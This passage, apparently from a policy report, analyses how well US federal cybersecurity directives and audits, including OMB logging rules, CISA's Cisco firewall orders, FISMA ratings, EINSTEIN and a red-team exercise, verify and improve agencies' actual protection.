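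But the scoring also explains some of the gap between 16 agencies and 3. An agency needed 80 percent to succeed on EDR and 100 percent to reach a logging tier. The agency that met 98 percent of its tier 1 requirements would have passed under the EDR rule. If OMB had scored EDR as it scored logging, some of the 16 would surely have failed, and perhaps most.

The 80 percent figure can also overstate how well an agency is protected. An agency that knows of 10,000 computers and has installed EDR on 8,000 reports 80 percent coverage. If it actually has 12,500 computers, true coverage is 64 percent, and the 2,500 uncounted machines are probably among the worst maintained. The target applied only to government-supplied equipment, so a contractor's own laptop didn't count. And the percentage measures only whether the software is installed, not whether the agency lets it block attacks or reads its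 alerts.

The last fifth of an agency's computers probably includes many of the hardest to cover, such as old servers that can't run modern software. EDR on 80 percent of machines is still far better than none, because an intruder who moves on from an uncovered machine will probably soon reach a covered one.

### OMB replaces the logging memorandum

On May 22, 2026, OMB replaced M-21-31 with memorandum M-26-14. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that the old memorandum had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that some requirements had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". He gave the example of keeping vast quantities of logs that had no clear use. Agencies had told GAO something similar three years earlier.

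The new memorandum gives agencies two objectives. The first is continuous monitoring, which means spotting unusual activity in real time and responding to it. The second is the ability to hunt for intruders and reconstruct what they did after a break-in. Agencies must also give CISA and the FBI logs on request when a federal network may have been compromised.

CISA had 90 days to write a "logging reference architecture", a guide to designing a system that meets the requirements. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gave the publication date as August 20, the ninetieth day. The agencies' deadlines run from that date, with a logging plan due to OMB and CISA by November 18, 2026. They then have to move up a new scale.

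| Requirement for each system | Level 1, by December 18, 2026 | Level 2, by February 16, 2027 | Level 3, by July 6, 2027 | Level 4, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets listed in a central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Listed assets with usable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Baseline logging requirements covered by alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| How long logs last | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |

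A fifth requirement covers the security of the logs themselves, such as encryption. A system's overall level is its lowest level on any of the five requirements. But agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level. Under the new rules, the agency that was stuck at tier 0 with 98 percent of its work done would get credit for that work, and an outsider could tell it apart from an agency that had barely begun.

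The percentages in the first two rows multiply, because the second applies only to assets counted in the first. For a system with 1,000 machines, Level 1 requires the agency to list 700 and have usable logs for half of those, or 350. Level 2 requires usable logs for 640 machines, and Level 3 for 810. An agency could therefore report on time in December that a system had met Level 1 while about two thirds of its machines had no usable logs.

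The memorandum is also inconsistent about storage. Under its minimum requirements, agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for at least six months. On the scale, only Level 4 includes that requirement, and Level 4 has no deadline. An agency that reaches Level 3 on time, with three months of searchable logs, will therefore meet its deadline but not the minimum requirements.

OMB gave agencies 410 days from the memorandum to the last deadline, compared with two years in 2021. That may be reasonable if agencies can build on earlier work and save money by storing less. But the deadlines fit the budget calendar as poorly as they did in 2021. Agencies had already prepared their fiscal year 2027 requests when the memorandum came out, so the first regular budget in which they can ask for new logging money begins on October 1, 2027, twelve weeks after Level 3 is due.

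One improvement in CISA's guide is an appendix that, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, helps an agency check whether its logging works in practice, for instance whether the data arrive in time. An agency that ran this check honestly would learn more than it could from a storage total, but the result depends on how thoroughly the agency assesses itself.

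### Devices that agencies had not listed

The first row of that table assumes that an agency knows roughly how many devices it has, because it needs that total to calculate 70 percent. Many agencies don't know, especially for equipment that people don't usually think of as computers. The "internet of things" covers networked objects such as cameras and sensors. "Operational technology" is equipment that controls physical processes, such as heating systems and laboratory machines. In July 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities by changing the passwords on programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, and disconnecting them.

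OMB told agencies in December 2023 to list these devices by the end of the following September. GAO (2024) reported that by July 2024 nine agencies already expected to miss the deadline. OMB updated the requirement in January 2025. For GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), auditors checked 22 civilian agencies against OMB's three requirements two years after the original deadline:

- 15 had set up an inventory.
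- 11 were keeping an inventory up to date.
- 10 had recorded all the required details of each device, such as its description and software version.

Only seven agencies had done all three. The other agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities.

A device inventory is about the simplest capability that OMB has asked for, since it doesn't detect or block anything. Yet four of the 15 agencies that had built one were not maintaining it. An inventory is out of date as soon as someone installs a new device, such as a thermostat, so without upkeep it is a one-time fix rather than a lasting capability.

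The law requires an agency to get a waiver if it wants to use a device that doesn't meet federal security standards, and no agency had reported one. It seems more likely that agencies without full inventories had not checked their devices than that every device met the standards. GAO had also found in 2024 that OMB gave Congress wrong figures on waivers because it hadn't verified them.

OMB shares the blame because it had issued no guidance on these inventories for fiscal year 2026 when GAO published its report on September 30, the last day of that fiscal year. GAO concluded that this lack of guidance left agencies with no clear reason to prioritize the work and no timeline for doing it. M-26-14 partly fills the gap because its inventory percentages include these devices.

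Responsibility for operational technology is also unclear within agencies. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposal from a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators for a CISA directive on this equipment. The coalition argued that the equipment falls into a "gray zone" between chief information officers and facilities managers, and that CISA does not fully know what agencies own. Some coalition members would presumably profit from such a directive, but the GAO figures support the complaint. The General Services Administration alone owns or leases 8,000 properties, many of which contain such equipment.

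Gaps in basic knowledge also appear in agencies' plans for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside. In *Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO found that almost all of 22 agencies had a plan, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance it examined, which included identifying the actors and assets on agency-wide systems. GAO assessed the plans rather than the networks, and agencies were continuing the work despite the gaps, but it is hard to check every device without a list of them.

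### What AI tools need from logs and inventories

Many AI-enabled defensive tools search logs for suspicious activity, so the records an agency keeps limit what they can find. Suppose an intruder signs in with a stolen password in January and starts copying personnel files in September. An agency at Level 1 need only keep logs for six months, so by September its records may go back no further than March. An AI tool could detect the copying, but it couldn't trace the January sign-in or identify the other accounts the intruder used that winter. At Level 3 the January records would still exist, but staff might have to load them from an archive before the tool could search them.

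Inventories help analysts respond to alerts. Suppose the tool detects an unfamiliar machine contacting a payroll server. If the inventory lists the machine as an air-conditioning controller, an analyst has good reason to disconnect it immediately. If the machine isn't listed, the analyst first has to find out what it is and who runs it, or risk disconnecting something a hospital ward depends on. A device that is missing from the inventory and also sends no logs is a bigger problem, because the tool may have no data about it and the analyst may never get an alert.

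Some AI tools depend on this groundwork less than others. A tool that searches software for flaws needs the software but not logs, though the agency still has to know which machines run that software before it can fix them. EDR products collect their own data, so an agency with good EDR coverage could use AI to sort EDR alerts even if its other logs were poor. But those alerts wouldn't cover the cameras, controllers and old servers that can't run EDR software.

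AI could also help with the groundwork by easing the shortage of analysts or identifying unlisted devices from their network traffic. An agency that records 13 billion events a day needs software to read them, and Federal News Network reported that agencies had come to need AI and machine learning tools to analyze their growing logs. M-26-14 requires CISA's guide to discuss uses of AI for monitoring and investigation. But AI can't recover records that nobody kept, and agencies would still have to pay for storage.

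OMB's scale mentions machine learning and AI only at Level 4, as an advanced way to refine alerts once an agency has logs for 95 percent of its listed assets. Executive Order 14409, issued 11 days after M-26-14, required CISA to issue directives and guidance on AI-enabled tools by July 2, 2026. That deadline fell seven weeks before CISA published the logging guide and more than five months before agencies had to have usable logs for even half of their listed devices.

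## Reported compliance and verified compliance

DHS independently verified agencies' compliance with two of the five directives that GAO audited in 2020 and relied on the agencies' own reports for the other three. It could check BOD 15-01, on critical flaws, and BOD 18-01, on web and email security, because they covered systems reachable from the internet. DHS used a commercial scanner to look for flaws and a tool it had built to check web and email settings.

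The directives on firewalls, Kaspersky software and high value assets dealt mostly with equipment inside agency networks, which the scanners couldn't reach, or with weaknesses in agency procedures, which they couldn't detect. CISA officials told GAO that they had no automated way to look inside the networks and too few people to check by hand. They also said each agency was responsible for managing its own repair plans, including verifying the work.

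The best evidence that directives work comes from the part of the government's networks that outsiders can see. DHS relied on its own scans when it reported that agencies were closing critical flaws faster, but it added up the agencies' own statements when it reported that they had finished the firewall work.

Some of these statements are hard to check even in principle. For example, an agency could have reported finding no Kaspersky software after either a careless search or a thorough one. Most agencies that reported finding none were probably right, since antivirus software is fairly easy to find on a machine the agency knows about. For high value assets, DHS's assessors found the weaknesses themselves but relied on the agencies to report the repairs.

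The DHS Secretary approved the completion memorandum for the firewall directive, BOD 16-02, on March 1, 2019, although CISA had not done the validation that DHS's own process calls for. But two of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample could not show that they had finished.

The two agencies make up 17 percent of a very small sample, and the true share among agencies of that size could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent. They may also have done the work and lost the paperwork. But DHS had recorded every agency as finished and had no evidence of its own that could have led it to question any of them. GAO's test was also fairly lenient, because the auditors worked from documents and did not inspect the firewalls.

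### A strategy for checking

GAO recommended that CISA develop a strategy for independently checking some agencies' claims, chosen by risk, and DHS agreed. According to GCN (2020), DHS planned to use two existing programs. Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation supplies monitoring tools that run inside agency networks, and CyberStat is a series of management reviews under OMB. DHS preferred automated reporting but conceded that it wasn't always possible. FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020) reported that DHS wanted the CyberStat reviews to validate agencies' results and show where agencies needed help.

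GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, because in April 2021 CISA revised the document that describes how it handles directives to include a risk-based approach to validating selected agency actions "as appropriate". GAO had asked for a strategy and CISA wrote one, so the closure seems fair, but it doesn't show how many claims CISA has checked since.

CISA's staff are now also supposed to decide early in drafting which data they will use to track and validate compliance. This may be the more useful change. A form can collect details that someone else can test, but only if its writers ask for them.

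### The 2025 order on Cisco firewalls

On September 25, 2025, CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 on two families of Cisco firewalls, the Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) and Firepower. Attackers were exploiting two flaws that Cisco had not fixed when the attacks began. The flaws let an outsider run commands on a firewall without a password. The attackers could also alter an ASA's read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. According to CISA's *ED 25-03*, Cisco connected the attacks to ArcaneDoor, a campaign identified in early 2024.

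The directive required agencies to do the following:

1. **Find the devices.** Identify every ASA and Firepower firewall immediately.
2. **Look for intruders.** By the end of September 26, the day after the order, copy the memory of every public-facing ASA hardware appliance and submit the copy to CISA for analysis. If the analysis detected a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device without turning it off, and work with CISA to evict the intruder.
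3. **Update.** Install Cisco's latest software by the same deadline on devices that would stay in service, and install later updates within 48 hours of their release.
4. **Retire old equipment.** Permanently disconnect ASA hardware by September 30 if Cisco's support for it ended by that date. An agency that couldn't do this had to update the device, explain which critical mission prevented the removal, and plan to retire it.
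5. **Report.** By October 2, send CISA a complete inventory on a template, with the actions taken on the devices and the results.

This order was much stricter than the 2016 firewall directive. CISA also did some of the verification itself. Its tools analyzed the memory copies, so an agency could not simply declare its ASA hardware clean. For the updates, though, CISA relied on what agencies entered in the template.

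On November 12, CISA announced that some of those entries were wrong because agencies had marked devices as "patched" after installing software that still contained the flaws. Help Net Security's *"Patched" but still exposed* quotes CISA as saying it was "tracking active exploitation" of these versions in civilian agencies.

CISA found the errors by analyzing the agencies' own data, presumably by comparing the software version recorded for each device with the list of fixed versions. This kind of check is effective and takes little work because it requires no site visits, but it works only for devices that an agency has listed with the correct version number. CISA announced the errors 41 days after the inventories were due, though it may have warned individual agencies sooner. Its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025), published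 that day, did not give the number of devices or agencies involved.

### Honest mistakes and box-ticking

The false entries look like mistakes. The CISA bulletin described organizations that "believed they had applied the necessary updates" but had not reached the minimum version. SecurityWeek reported that some agencies could not find the latest software for their devices. An official trying to hide an unpatched firewall would probably not have reported a version number that showed it was unpatched.

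Cisco's version numbers make this mistake easy because Cisco maintains several lines of ASA software and fixes each one separately. Cisco's later advisory on the same firewalls listed 9.16.4.92 as the first fixed release in one line and 9.20.4.30 as the first in another. A device running 9.20.3 would have a higher number than the fixed release in the older line and still lack the fix. An administrator who had about a day to update every firewall could easily install a newer version, see the update succeed and mark the device as patched.

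A technician who ticks "patched" without looking up the version isn't lying, but has treated completing the form as the whole task. A one-day deadline encourages this, because the form is due whether or not anyone has had time to check the work.

CISA's method would also miss most deliberate falsehoods. An agency that invented a version number would pass, so the errors that came to light would mostly be honest mistakes. GAO did not report why the two agencies couldn't prove they had finished the 2016 firewall work, so it is unclear whether they misreported deliberately. There is little public evidence of deliberate misreporting, but nobody has looked for it very hard.

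Mistaken reports and knowingly false ones need different remedies. CISA responded to the mistaken reports about Cisco firewalls by publishing the minimum version for each software line, which helps anyone who was trying to comply. Penalties or signed declarations would have helped much less, since a person who sincerely believes that a firewall is up to date will sign. An agency that knowingly files false reports would need independent checks, and probably some consequence for failing them.

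### Malware that survived the update

A firewall running the right software version could still be infected. On April 23, 2026, CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described malware called FIRESTARTER that survives software updates and restarts. CISA had found it after its continuous monitoring detected suspicious connections on a Firepower device at an unnamed civilian agency.

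According to The Record's account of the attack, the attackers planted FIRESTARTER before September 25, 2025, the day of the emergency directive. They used a second program, Line Viper, to open remote connections that bypassed the agency's login rules, and they used accounts that still existed but were inactive. Line Viper gave them access to everything on the device, including administrators' credentials and private encryption keys. In March 2026 they returned through FIRESTARTER without needing either of the original flaws.

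Cisco found that the malware persisted in the base operating system, underneath the firewall software. Installing the fixed release from September 2025 closed the two flaws but left the malware in place. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated the warning, so the problem was not specific to how US agencies had applied the update.

The original directive did not clearly require anyone to look for an intruder on the infected machine. It required memory copies only from public-facing ASA hardware, and for devices running Firepower's own software it required only the update. The infected machine was a Firepower device running ASA software, a combination that CISA had listed separately from ASA hardware. CISA had some reason to treat Firepower devices differently, since their startup check would have caught the tampering with read-only memory that CISA already knew about, but the attackers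 had found another place to hide.

Checking for FIRESTARTER is also harder than reading a version number. Cisco published a command that looks for a running process called "lina_cs". But attackers can change the name, so an empty result doesn't prove that the device is clean. A legitimate process with the same name sometimes gets stuck, which produces a false alarm. Cisco recommends wiping the device and reinstalling its software. If attackers have broken into the device, Cisco also recommends replacing every password, certificate and key on it. Unplugging the device also removes the malware, although an ordinary restart does not. But unplugging it erases the memory that investigators need to examine, which is probably why CISA told organizations not to do so without its instruction.

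CISA updated the emergency directive the same day. According to SecurityWeek, agencies had to finish the new checks and updates by April 24, hard-reset their devices by April 30, and send another inventory by May 1. CISA warned that agencies that had already completed the required updates were "still susceptible". It has since required agencies to look for intruders as part of some routine patching orders under BOD 26-04. ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026) reported this requirement for one flaw.

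"Patched" turned out to cover several separate questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Question about a firewall | Evidence that would help answer it | What CISA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff install an update? | The agency's report | Agencies reported that they had |
| Does the new version contain the fix? | The version number, compared with a list of fixed versions | On some devices it did not |
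| Did an intruder get in before the update? | Analysis of a copy of the device's memory | On at least one device, yes |
| Has the agency listed every firewall? | A search that doesn't start from the agency's own list | CISA asked for a second inventory seven months after the first |

If CISA ordered agencies to install AI-enabled defensive tools, outside scans couldn't detect many of them because they run inside agency networks. CISA would depend on agencies' forms or on the monitoring tools it already has there. It would learn very little from a box marked "installed" and could learn more by asking for the software version, the number of machines covered, and what staff did about the last few serious alerts. Those answers could still be wrong, but CISA could compare them with other records, as it did with the Cisco versions.

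### What inspectors general rate

Inspectors general can look where CISA's scanners can't. They work inside the department but outside the chief information officer's reporting chain. The questions for the yearly FISMA evaluations come from a common list. For example, OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) set the questions for that year's reviews. (CIGIE is the inspectors general's joint council.)

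GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) explains the scoring. The questions cover five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. The inspector general rates the agency on a five-level scale for each function, then rates its whole program "effective" or "not effective". The right-hand column below applies the levels to an imaginary agency's patching.

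| Level | What it means | How the agency patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to events | Administrators patch when someone raises an alarm |
| 2, defined | Written policies that staff follow inconsistently | A manual sets a 15-day limit, and some offices ignore it |
| 3, consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks measures of how well they work | Every office follows the manual, and nobody tracks the results |
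| 4, managed and measurable | The agency measures results and uses them to make changes | Managers track repair times and send help to slow offices |
| 5, optimized | Good practice is routine, and the agency updates it as threats change | The agency regularly revises its limits as attackers speed up |

The usual threshold for "effective" is Level 4, which requires an agency to measure its own performance. An agency whose offices all patch on time but that doesn't measure its performance can therefore get the same overall rating as one with no policy at all. The threshold is high for a good reason, since an agency that never measures its patching won't notice when it starts to fall behind. But the rating reflects how an agency manages security much more than whether its firewalls are up to date.

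Inspectors general rated most of the 23 large civilian agencies not effective in every year from 2017 to 2022. They rated 7 effective in fiscal year 2020, and the share stayed between 22 and 30 percent from 2017 to 2020. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* reports that 18 were not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022, which leaves 5 and 8 effective. The 2022 share, 35 percent, is the highest of the six years, but with only 23 agencies, a rise of one over 2020 means little.

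Agencies' chief information officers reported each year on ten government-wide targets, such as being able to detect unauthorized equipment across 95 percent of hardware. GAO found that the number of agencies that reported meeting all or most of the targets increased between 2018 and 2020, while the share of agencies that inspectors general rated effective hardly changed. Officials at all 24 agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Defense Department, also believed that FISMA had improved their programs, 14 to a great extent and 10 to a moderate extent.

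Reported and verified compliance can differ without either being wrong, because an agency can install a lot of useful equipment and climb from Level 1 to Level 3 while remaining "not effective." Officials also have a reason to rate their own programs generously.

### GAO's objections and OMB's reply

GAO criticized the ratings because unclear parts of OMB's guidance led inspectors general to apply it inconsistently. It also objected that the two-grade scale did not distinguish agencies close to the threshold from those far below it. The guidance for 2020 and 2021 also let an inspector general call a program effective below Level 4, so two agencies at Level 3 could receive opposite ratings.

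GAO recommended clearer guidance and a more precise overall scale. OMB rejected both, partly because it wanted inspectors general to have the flexibility to adapt their reviews. That concern is reasonable, since a small agency with little sensitive data may be adequately protected at Level 3, and its inspector general is well placed to judge. But inspectors general could keep their flexibility in how they test and still report the results on a finer scale. They already assign a level to each of the five functions, so a more precise overall rating doesn't seem to require extra testing.

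The Small Business Administration's record shows how a high grade in one area can hide weaknesses elsewhere. It was one of the three agencies that reached the top tier for event logging under M-21-31 in 2023. But FedScoop reported that an independent auditor found its security program largely ineffective in fiscal year 2025, below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas. The exception was incident response, where it earned the top level, "optimized". Good logs help with incident response, so the agency's success with the memorandum may have been real and lasting. In the rest of the program, the agency had written policies but not carried them out consistently.

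The yearly reviews also recheck earlier problems, unlike a one-time report to CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen made 19 recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs, only two of them new. Some of the older ones concerned weaknesses found in earlier audits. The department did not concur with the recommendations. The firm closed six other recommendations from earlier audits after confirming that the department had resolved the problems. If all 17 older recommendations carried over, the department began with 23 and resolved about a quarter.

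Agencies eventually act on most audit findings. Of the roughly 3,800 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO made between 2010 and January 2022, agencies had yet to carry out about 880, or 23 percent. But GAO had been following some of the completed ones for years.

### Why the yearly review misses particular directives

The yearly review rates an agency's program as a whole, as the Department of Education Office of Inspector General (2025) did for that department, so the overall rating can't show whether the agency met the deadlines in BOD 22-01 or had the right software on its Cisco firewalls. An inspector general can also examine a single requirement, as the US Agency for International Development's did with event logging, but a directive can take effect and end without such a check.

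The timing of audits also makes it hard to verify compliance. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* reports Ernst & Young's assessment of the department's program as of July 31, 2025. CISA issued the Cisco directive eight weeks later, so that year's audit could not have tested whether the department had complied. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), also for fiscal year 2025, came out on July 14, 2026, more than nine months after the fiscal year ended. By then CISA had found the wrong versions, the attackers had returned to at least one firewall, and CISA had rewritten the directive.

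The same timetable would apply to AI-enabled tools. If an agency installed one in the fall of 2026 and its inspector general kept to the July 31 cutoff, the fiscal year 2027 review would be the first to cover the tool. With a delay like the EPA's, the results would appear in the summer of 2028.

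## Whether verified controls stopped attackers

An agency can meet a security order, have an auditor confirm it, and still lose data to an intruder. The order may address a weakness the intruder doesn't use, or its deadline may fall after the attack. A tool may also work as intended but raise an alert that nobody reads. CISA has published detailed accounts of all of these at civilian agencies.

Those accounts can't show how often compliance fails. They overrepresent failures because CISA publishes cases that offer lessons, and an attack that fails against a patched server gives it little to report.

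### EINSTEIN and the threats it knew

Since 2003 DHS has run EINSTEIN, a system that monitors traffic where agencies' networks meet the internet. The first version recorded which machines exchanged data. The second, from 2009, raised an alert when traffic matched a "signature", a pattern known from earlier attacks. The third, from 2013, could block some matching traffic. OMB ordered almost all agencies to use the detection service, and a 2015 law required them to send all their external traffic through the system. By the end of fiscal year 2014, DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on it.

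GAO's *Information Security* (2016) reported that EINSTEIN detected attacks only by matching known signatures. A Senate committee quoted in Lawfare compared this to police having no fingerprints on file for a burglar they have never seen. GAO checked the signatures against 489 flaws in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and found some coverage for 29, about 6 percent.

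DHS officials replied that agencies' own tools could handle such flaws and that EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign governments, which often exploit unannounced flaws. But the officials told GAO that they had no way to identify a flaw before someone announced it. By their own account, EINSTEIN was weakest against the kind of attack it was meant to stop. It did better against known groups and campaigns. GAO examined 12 advanced threats and found reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of the other four.

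DHS's performance measures didn't reveal this weakness. DHS reported that in fiscal year 2014 its sensors monitored 88.5 percent of the internet traffic of 23 agencies, and that it notified agencies of 87 percent of detected incidents within 30 minutes. Neither figure counts the attacks that EINSTEIN missed. The 87 percent figure was also questionable, because DHS could not show that it had sent 12 of the 24 notices GAO checked. GAO also compared records for 74 notices at five agencies, which had received 56 and considered 31 of those timely and useful.

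At the time of the first audit, only 5 of the 23 agencies were receiving any blocking service from EINSTEIN. By September 2017, all 23 had the part that diverts connections to known malicious addresses, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2018). But officials at 13 agencies said some of their external traffic still bypassed the sensors. EINSTEIN couldn't scan encrypted traffic, and DHS still had no measure of whether the system worked.

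### What SolarWinds showed about detection

In the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, intruders got into at least nine federal agencies through a backdoor hidden in the company's network management software, according to SC Media's *CISA bolsters cyber response, but gaps remain*. EINSTEIN didn't catch them. The private security company FireEye detected the campaign before the government did, CyberScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that EINSTEIN "continues to perform as it was designed" and that it was not designed to detect unknown threats. An agency could therefore have sent all its traffic through EINSTEIN, as the law required, and received no warning.

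In 2016, GAO had urged DHS to consider upgrading EINSTEIN with anomaly detection, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) disclosed that it already had an AI and machine-learning tool looking for suspicious traffic at two internet providers, and that this tool also missed the intrusion. CISA did not state how much of the affected agencies' traffic passed through those two sites, so the tool may have had little chance of catching it. But CISA added that commercial products using methods other than signatures had also failed, and that it knew of no organization whose anomaly detection would have caught the campaign. Machine learning has improved greatly since 2020.

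A much simpler control did stop the attackers on some networks. CISA agreed with Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware, because the backdoor had to contact its operators to be useful. CISA had seen networks where the malware was present but the firewall blocked its attempts to connect, and the attackers got no further.

The same malware reached networks with and without the control, which makes this about as close to a natural experiment as the public record offers. CISA gave no counts, and organizations with strict firewalls may be better run in other ways, but the mechanism is direct enough that such differences matter little. Federal guidance already recommended this kind of blocking. CISA told Wyden that ordering specific settings broadly would be impractical because agencies' needs differ, and that blocking would not work against every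 kind of intrusion. It also had no data on how many agencies had followed its older advice to divide their networks into segments, which makes it harder for an intruder to move around.

EINSTEIN was useful once someone else had discovered an attack. After investigators learned which addresses the SolarWinds malware contacted, CISA searched EINSTEIN's traffic records for other agencies that might have been compromised. In Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*, Suzanne Spaulding, who once led the part of DHS that became CISA, described a similar use after the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, when DHS loaded that attack's signature into EINSTEIN to protect other agencies.

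### Two break-ins before the patch was due

In the summer of 2024, attackers twice entered a large civilian agency's network through the same flaw in GeoServer, a program that publishes map data. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. CISA (2025) described the incident on September 23, 2025, without naming the agency.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 30 | The flaw becomes public |
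| July 11 | Attackers enter the first GeoServer |
| July 15 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog; the agency's EDR software detects one of the attackers' tools on the first server, and nobody notices the alert |
| July 24 | Attackers enter the second GeoServer |
| July 29 | Two weeks after the listing, the default KEV deadline |
| July 31 | EDR flags a suspicious file on a database server, and analysts begin to respond |

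Attackers entered the agency's second server on July 24, which CISA confirmed was within the time BOD 22-01 allowed for patching. The directive had not yet set a deadline when they entered the first server.

The older 15-day rule for critical flaws on internet-facing systems, BOD 19-02, would not have prevented the first break-in either. Even if CISA's scanner had found the flaw on June 30, the agency would have had until July 15 to fix it. But with a prompt scan, the second server would have been overdue by July 24.

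Toulas (2026), in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*, reported that BOD 26-04, the successor to both directives, cut some deadlines to as little as three days. If that limit had run from the KEV listing, the agency would have had to patch by July 18. Patching by then would have kept the attackers off the second server, but they would still have been on the first, from which they moved to a web server and then to the database server.

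EDR gave the agency its best chance to limit the damage. On July 15 it detected Stowaway, a tool that relays an attacker's traffic through a compromised machine into the rest of a network. No one read the alert for 16 days, while the attackers scanned the agency's internal systems. The web server had no endpoint protection. An agency could meet OMB's 2023 target for EDR with one machine in five uncovered, so it could have a gap like this one and still receive full credit.

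The software eventually exposed the intrusion, and staff then used it to contain the attackers. But the agency hadn't tested its incident response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency couldn't give CISA remote access to its central log system, so at first CISA couldn't review all the logs. CISA also had to wait for the agency's change control board before it could install its own EDR software.

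### Five months undetected

CISA sometimes tests agencies through an exercise called SILENTSHIELD, in which a "red team" of its own staff attacks an agency as a foreign government's hackers would, without warning the agency's defenders. CISA (2024) published the results of one such exercise, carried out in 2023 against a large, unnamed civilian organization. The team spent about five months attacking and three more working with the defenders to improve detection.

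The testers first broke in through a web server that the organization had left unpatched for three months. They promptly told a few trusted insiders about the flaw, but the organization still took more than two weeks to apply the patch and never fully investigated the affected servers. The break-in gave the team control of one part of the network, which ran the Solaris operating system.

The team got into the Windows part of the network separately, by phishing an employee. There it found a file of unencrypted passwords left behind by a former employee. Two of the accounts it later used had administrator rights and passwords more than eight years old. The team gained control of the whole Windows domain and moved from it to a machine in another federal organization's network. It also reached several high value assets, which BOD 18-02 covers, and found no noticeable extra protection on the servers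 it accessed.

According to CISA, the defenders did not detect the team at any point in the first phase. After meeting its main goals, the team switched to a wider range of tools, many typical of less skilled attackers, to get the defenders' attention. A bug in the team's software once sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in an afternoon, and the organization's tools didn't flag it as abnormal. When CISA told the security operations center about the exercise, five months in, staff there did not appear to be investigating any of the team's activity.

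The testers did not go entirely undetected, because parts of the defense worked. EDR products caught and quarantined several of their tools, including the first phishing payload, but analysts didn't always review those alerts as part of their daily work. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behavior on the Solaris servers but never told the security operations center. The organization's identity management system blocked some common ways of reusing stolen credentials, which forced the testers to find others.

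The defenders' detection was also too narrow. When they found one of the team's programs, they wrote a rule that caught several similar ones but missed six other families of tools. They kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, while Level 1 of OMB's 2026 logging scale requires six months. CISA advised looking for behavior, such as an unexpected new service on a server, instead of the signatures of particular tools.

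This exercise is stronger evidence about protection than a FISMA rating because it measured what happened when someone attacked. But it covered only one organization, and the testers had months to work and could build their own tools, as a foreign intelligence service could but most criminals couldn't. Because of the exercise, analysts began reviewing EDR alerts promptly and spotted new attempts to move between machines. The organization also removed more than 30 percent of its Windows service accounts, which it judged unnecessary.

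### Evidence that the directives reduced exposure

Attackers got in through a known, unpatched flaw in both the GeoServer case and the red-team exercise, so rules that make agencies patch faster address a weakness that attackers use. Agencies did patch faster under BOD 15-01, and CISA reports a large fall in the number of flaws in its KEV catalog that stayed open for more than 45 days. An attacker who scans federal networks for old flaws probably finds far fewer than in 2015. That is a gain, though nobody can calculate how many break-ins it has prevented.

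Attackers' speed limits how much patching can help. CISA found that three quarters of the flaws attackers exploit are in use within 28 days of disclosure. An agency that patched everything on day 28 would therefore have patched only a quarter of these flaws before the first attack. Patching late still helps, because the first attack on a flaw rarely hits any given agency and attackers often keep using the flaw for years.

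Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the orders. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the average repair time among critical infrastructure organizations enrolled in CISA's scanning service fell from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024. CISA's directives don't bind these organizations. Enrollment nearly doubled over the same period, to 7,791, so the later average includes many organizations that the earlier one didn't, and the change among those enrolled throughout could be larger or smaller.

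### Why breach counts can't settle the question

Agencies can report only the break-ins they notice. The GeoServer agency would have reported nothing for almost three weeks, and the organization in CISA's exercise nothing for five months. Agencies with poor logs may also lack the records that would reveal an intruder.

Better defenses can also make the figures look worse. Suppose an agency suffers 100 break-ins one year and notices 20. The next year, better tools cut break-ins to 60, and analysts notice 40. Reported incidents have doubled, although break-ins have fallen by 40 percent.

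There is also no comparison group of civilian agencies outside the orders, because DHS's directives generally reach every civilian agency on the same day. Many Defense Department and intelligence agency systems are exempt, but those agencies face different attackers and keep much of their record secret. State governments and private operators that volunteer for CISA's scans are the nearest substitute, but the KEV catalog is public, so they receive part of the treatment too.

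DHS issues many directives because attacks are increasing, so a rise in incidents after a directive may reflect the threat that prompted it. A directive that worked could also push attackers toward agencies that were slower to comply. The difference in harm between fast and slow agencies would then be larger than the total reduction in harm.

### Data that would allow a real test

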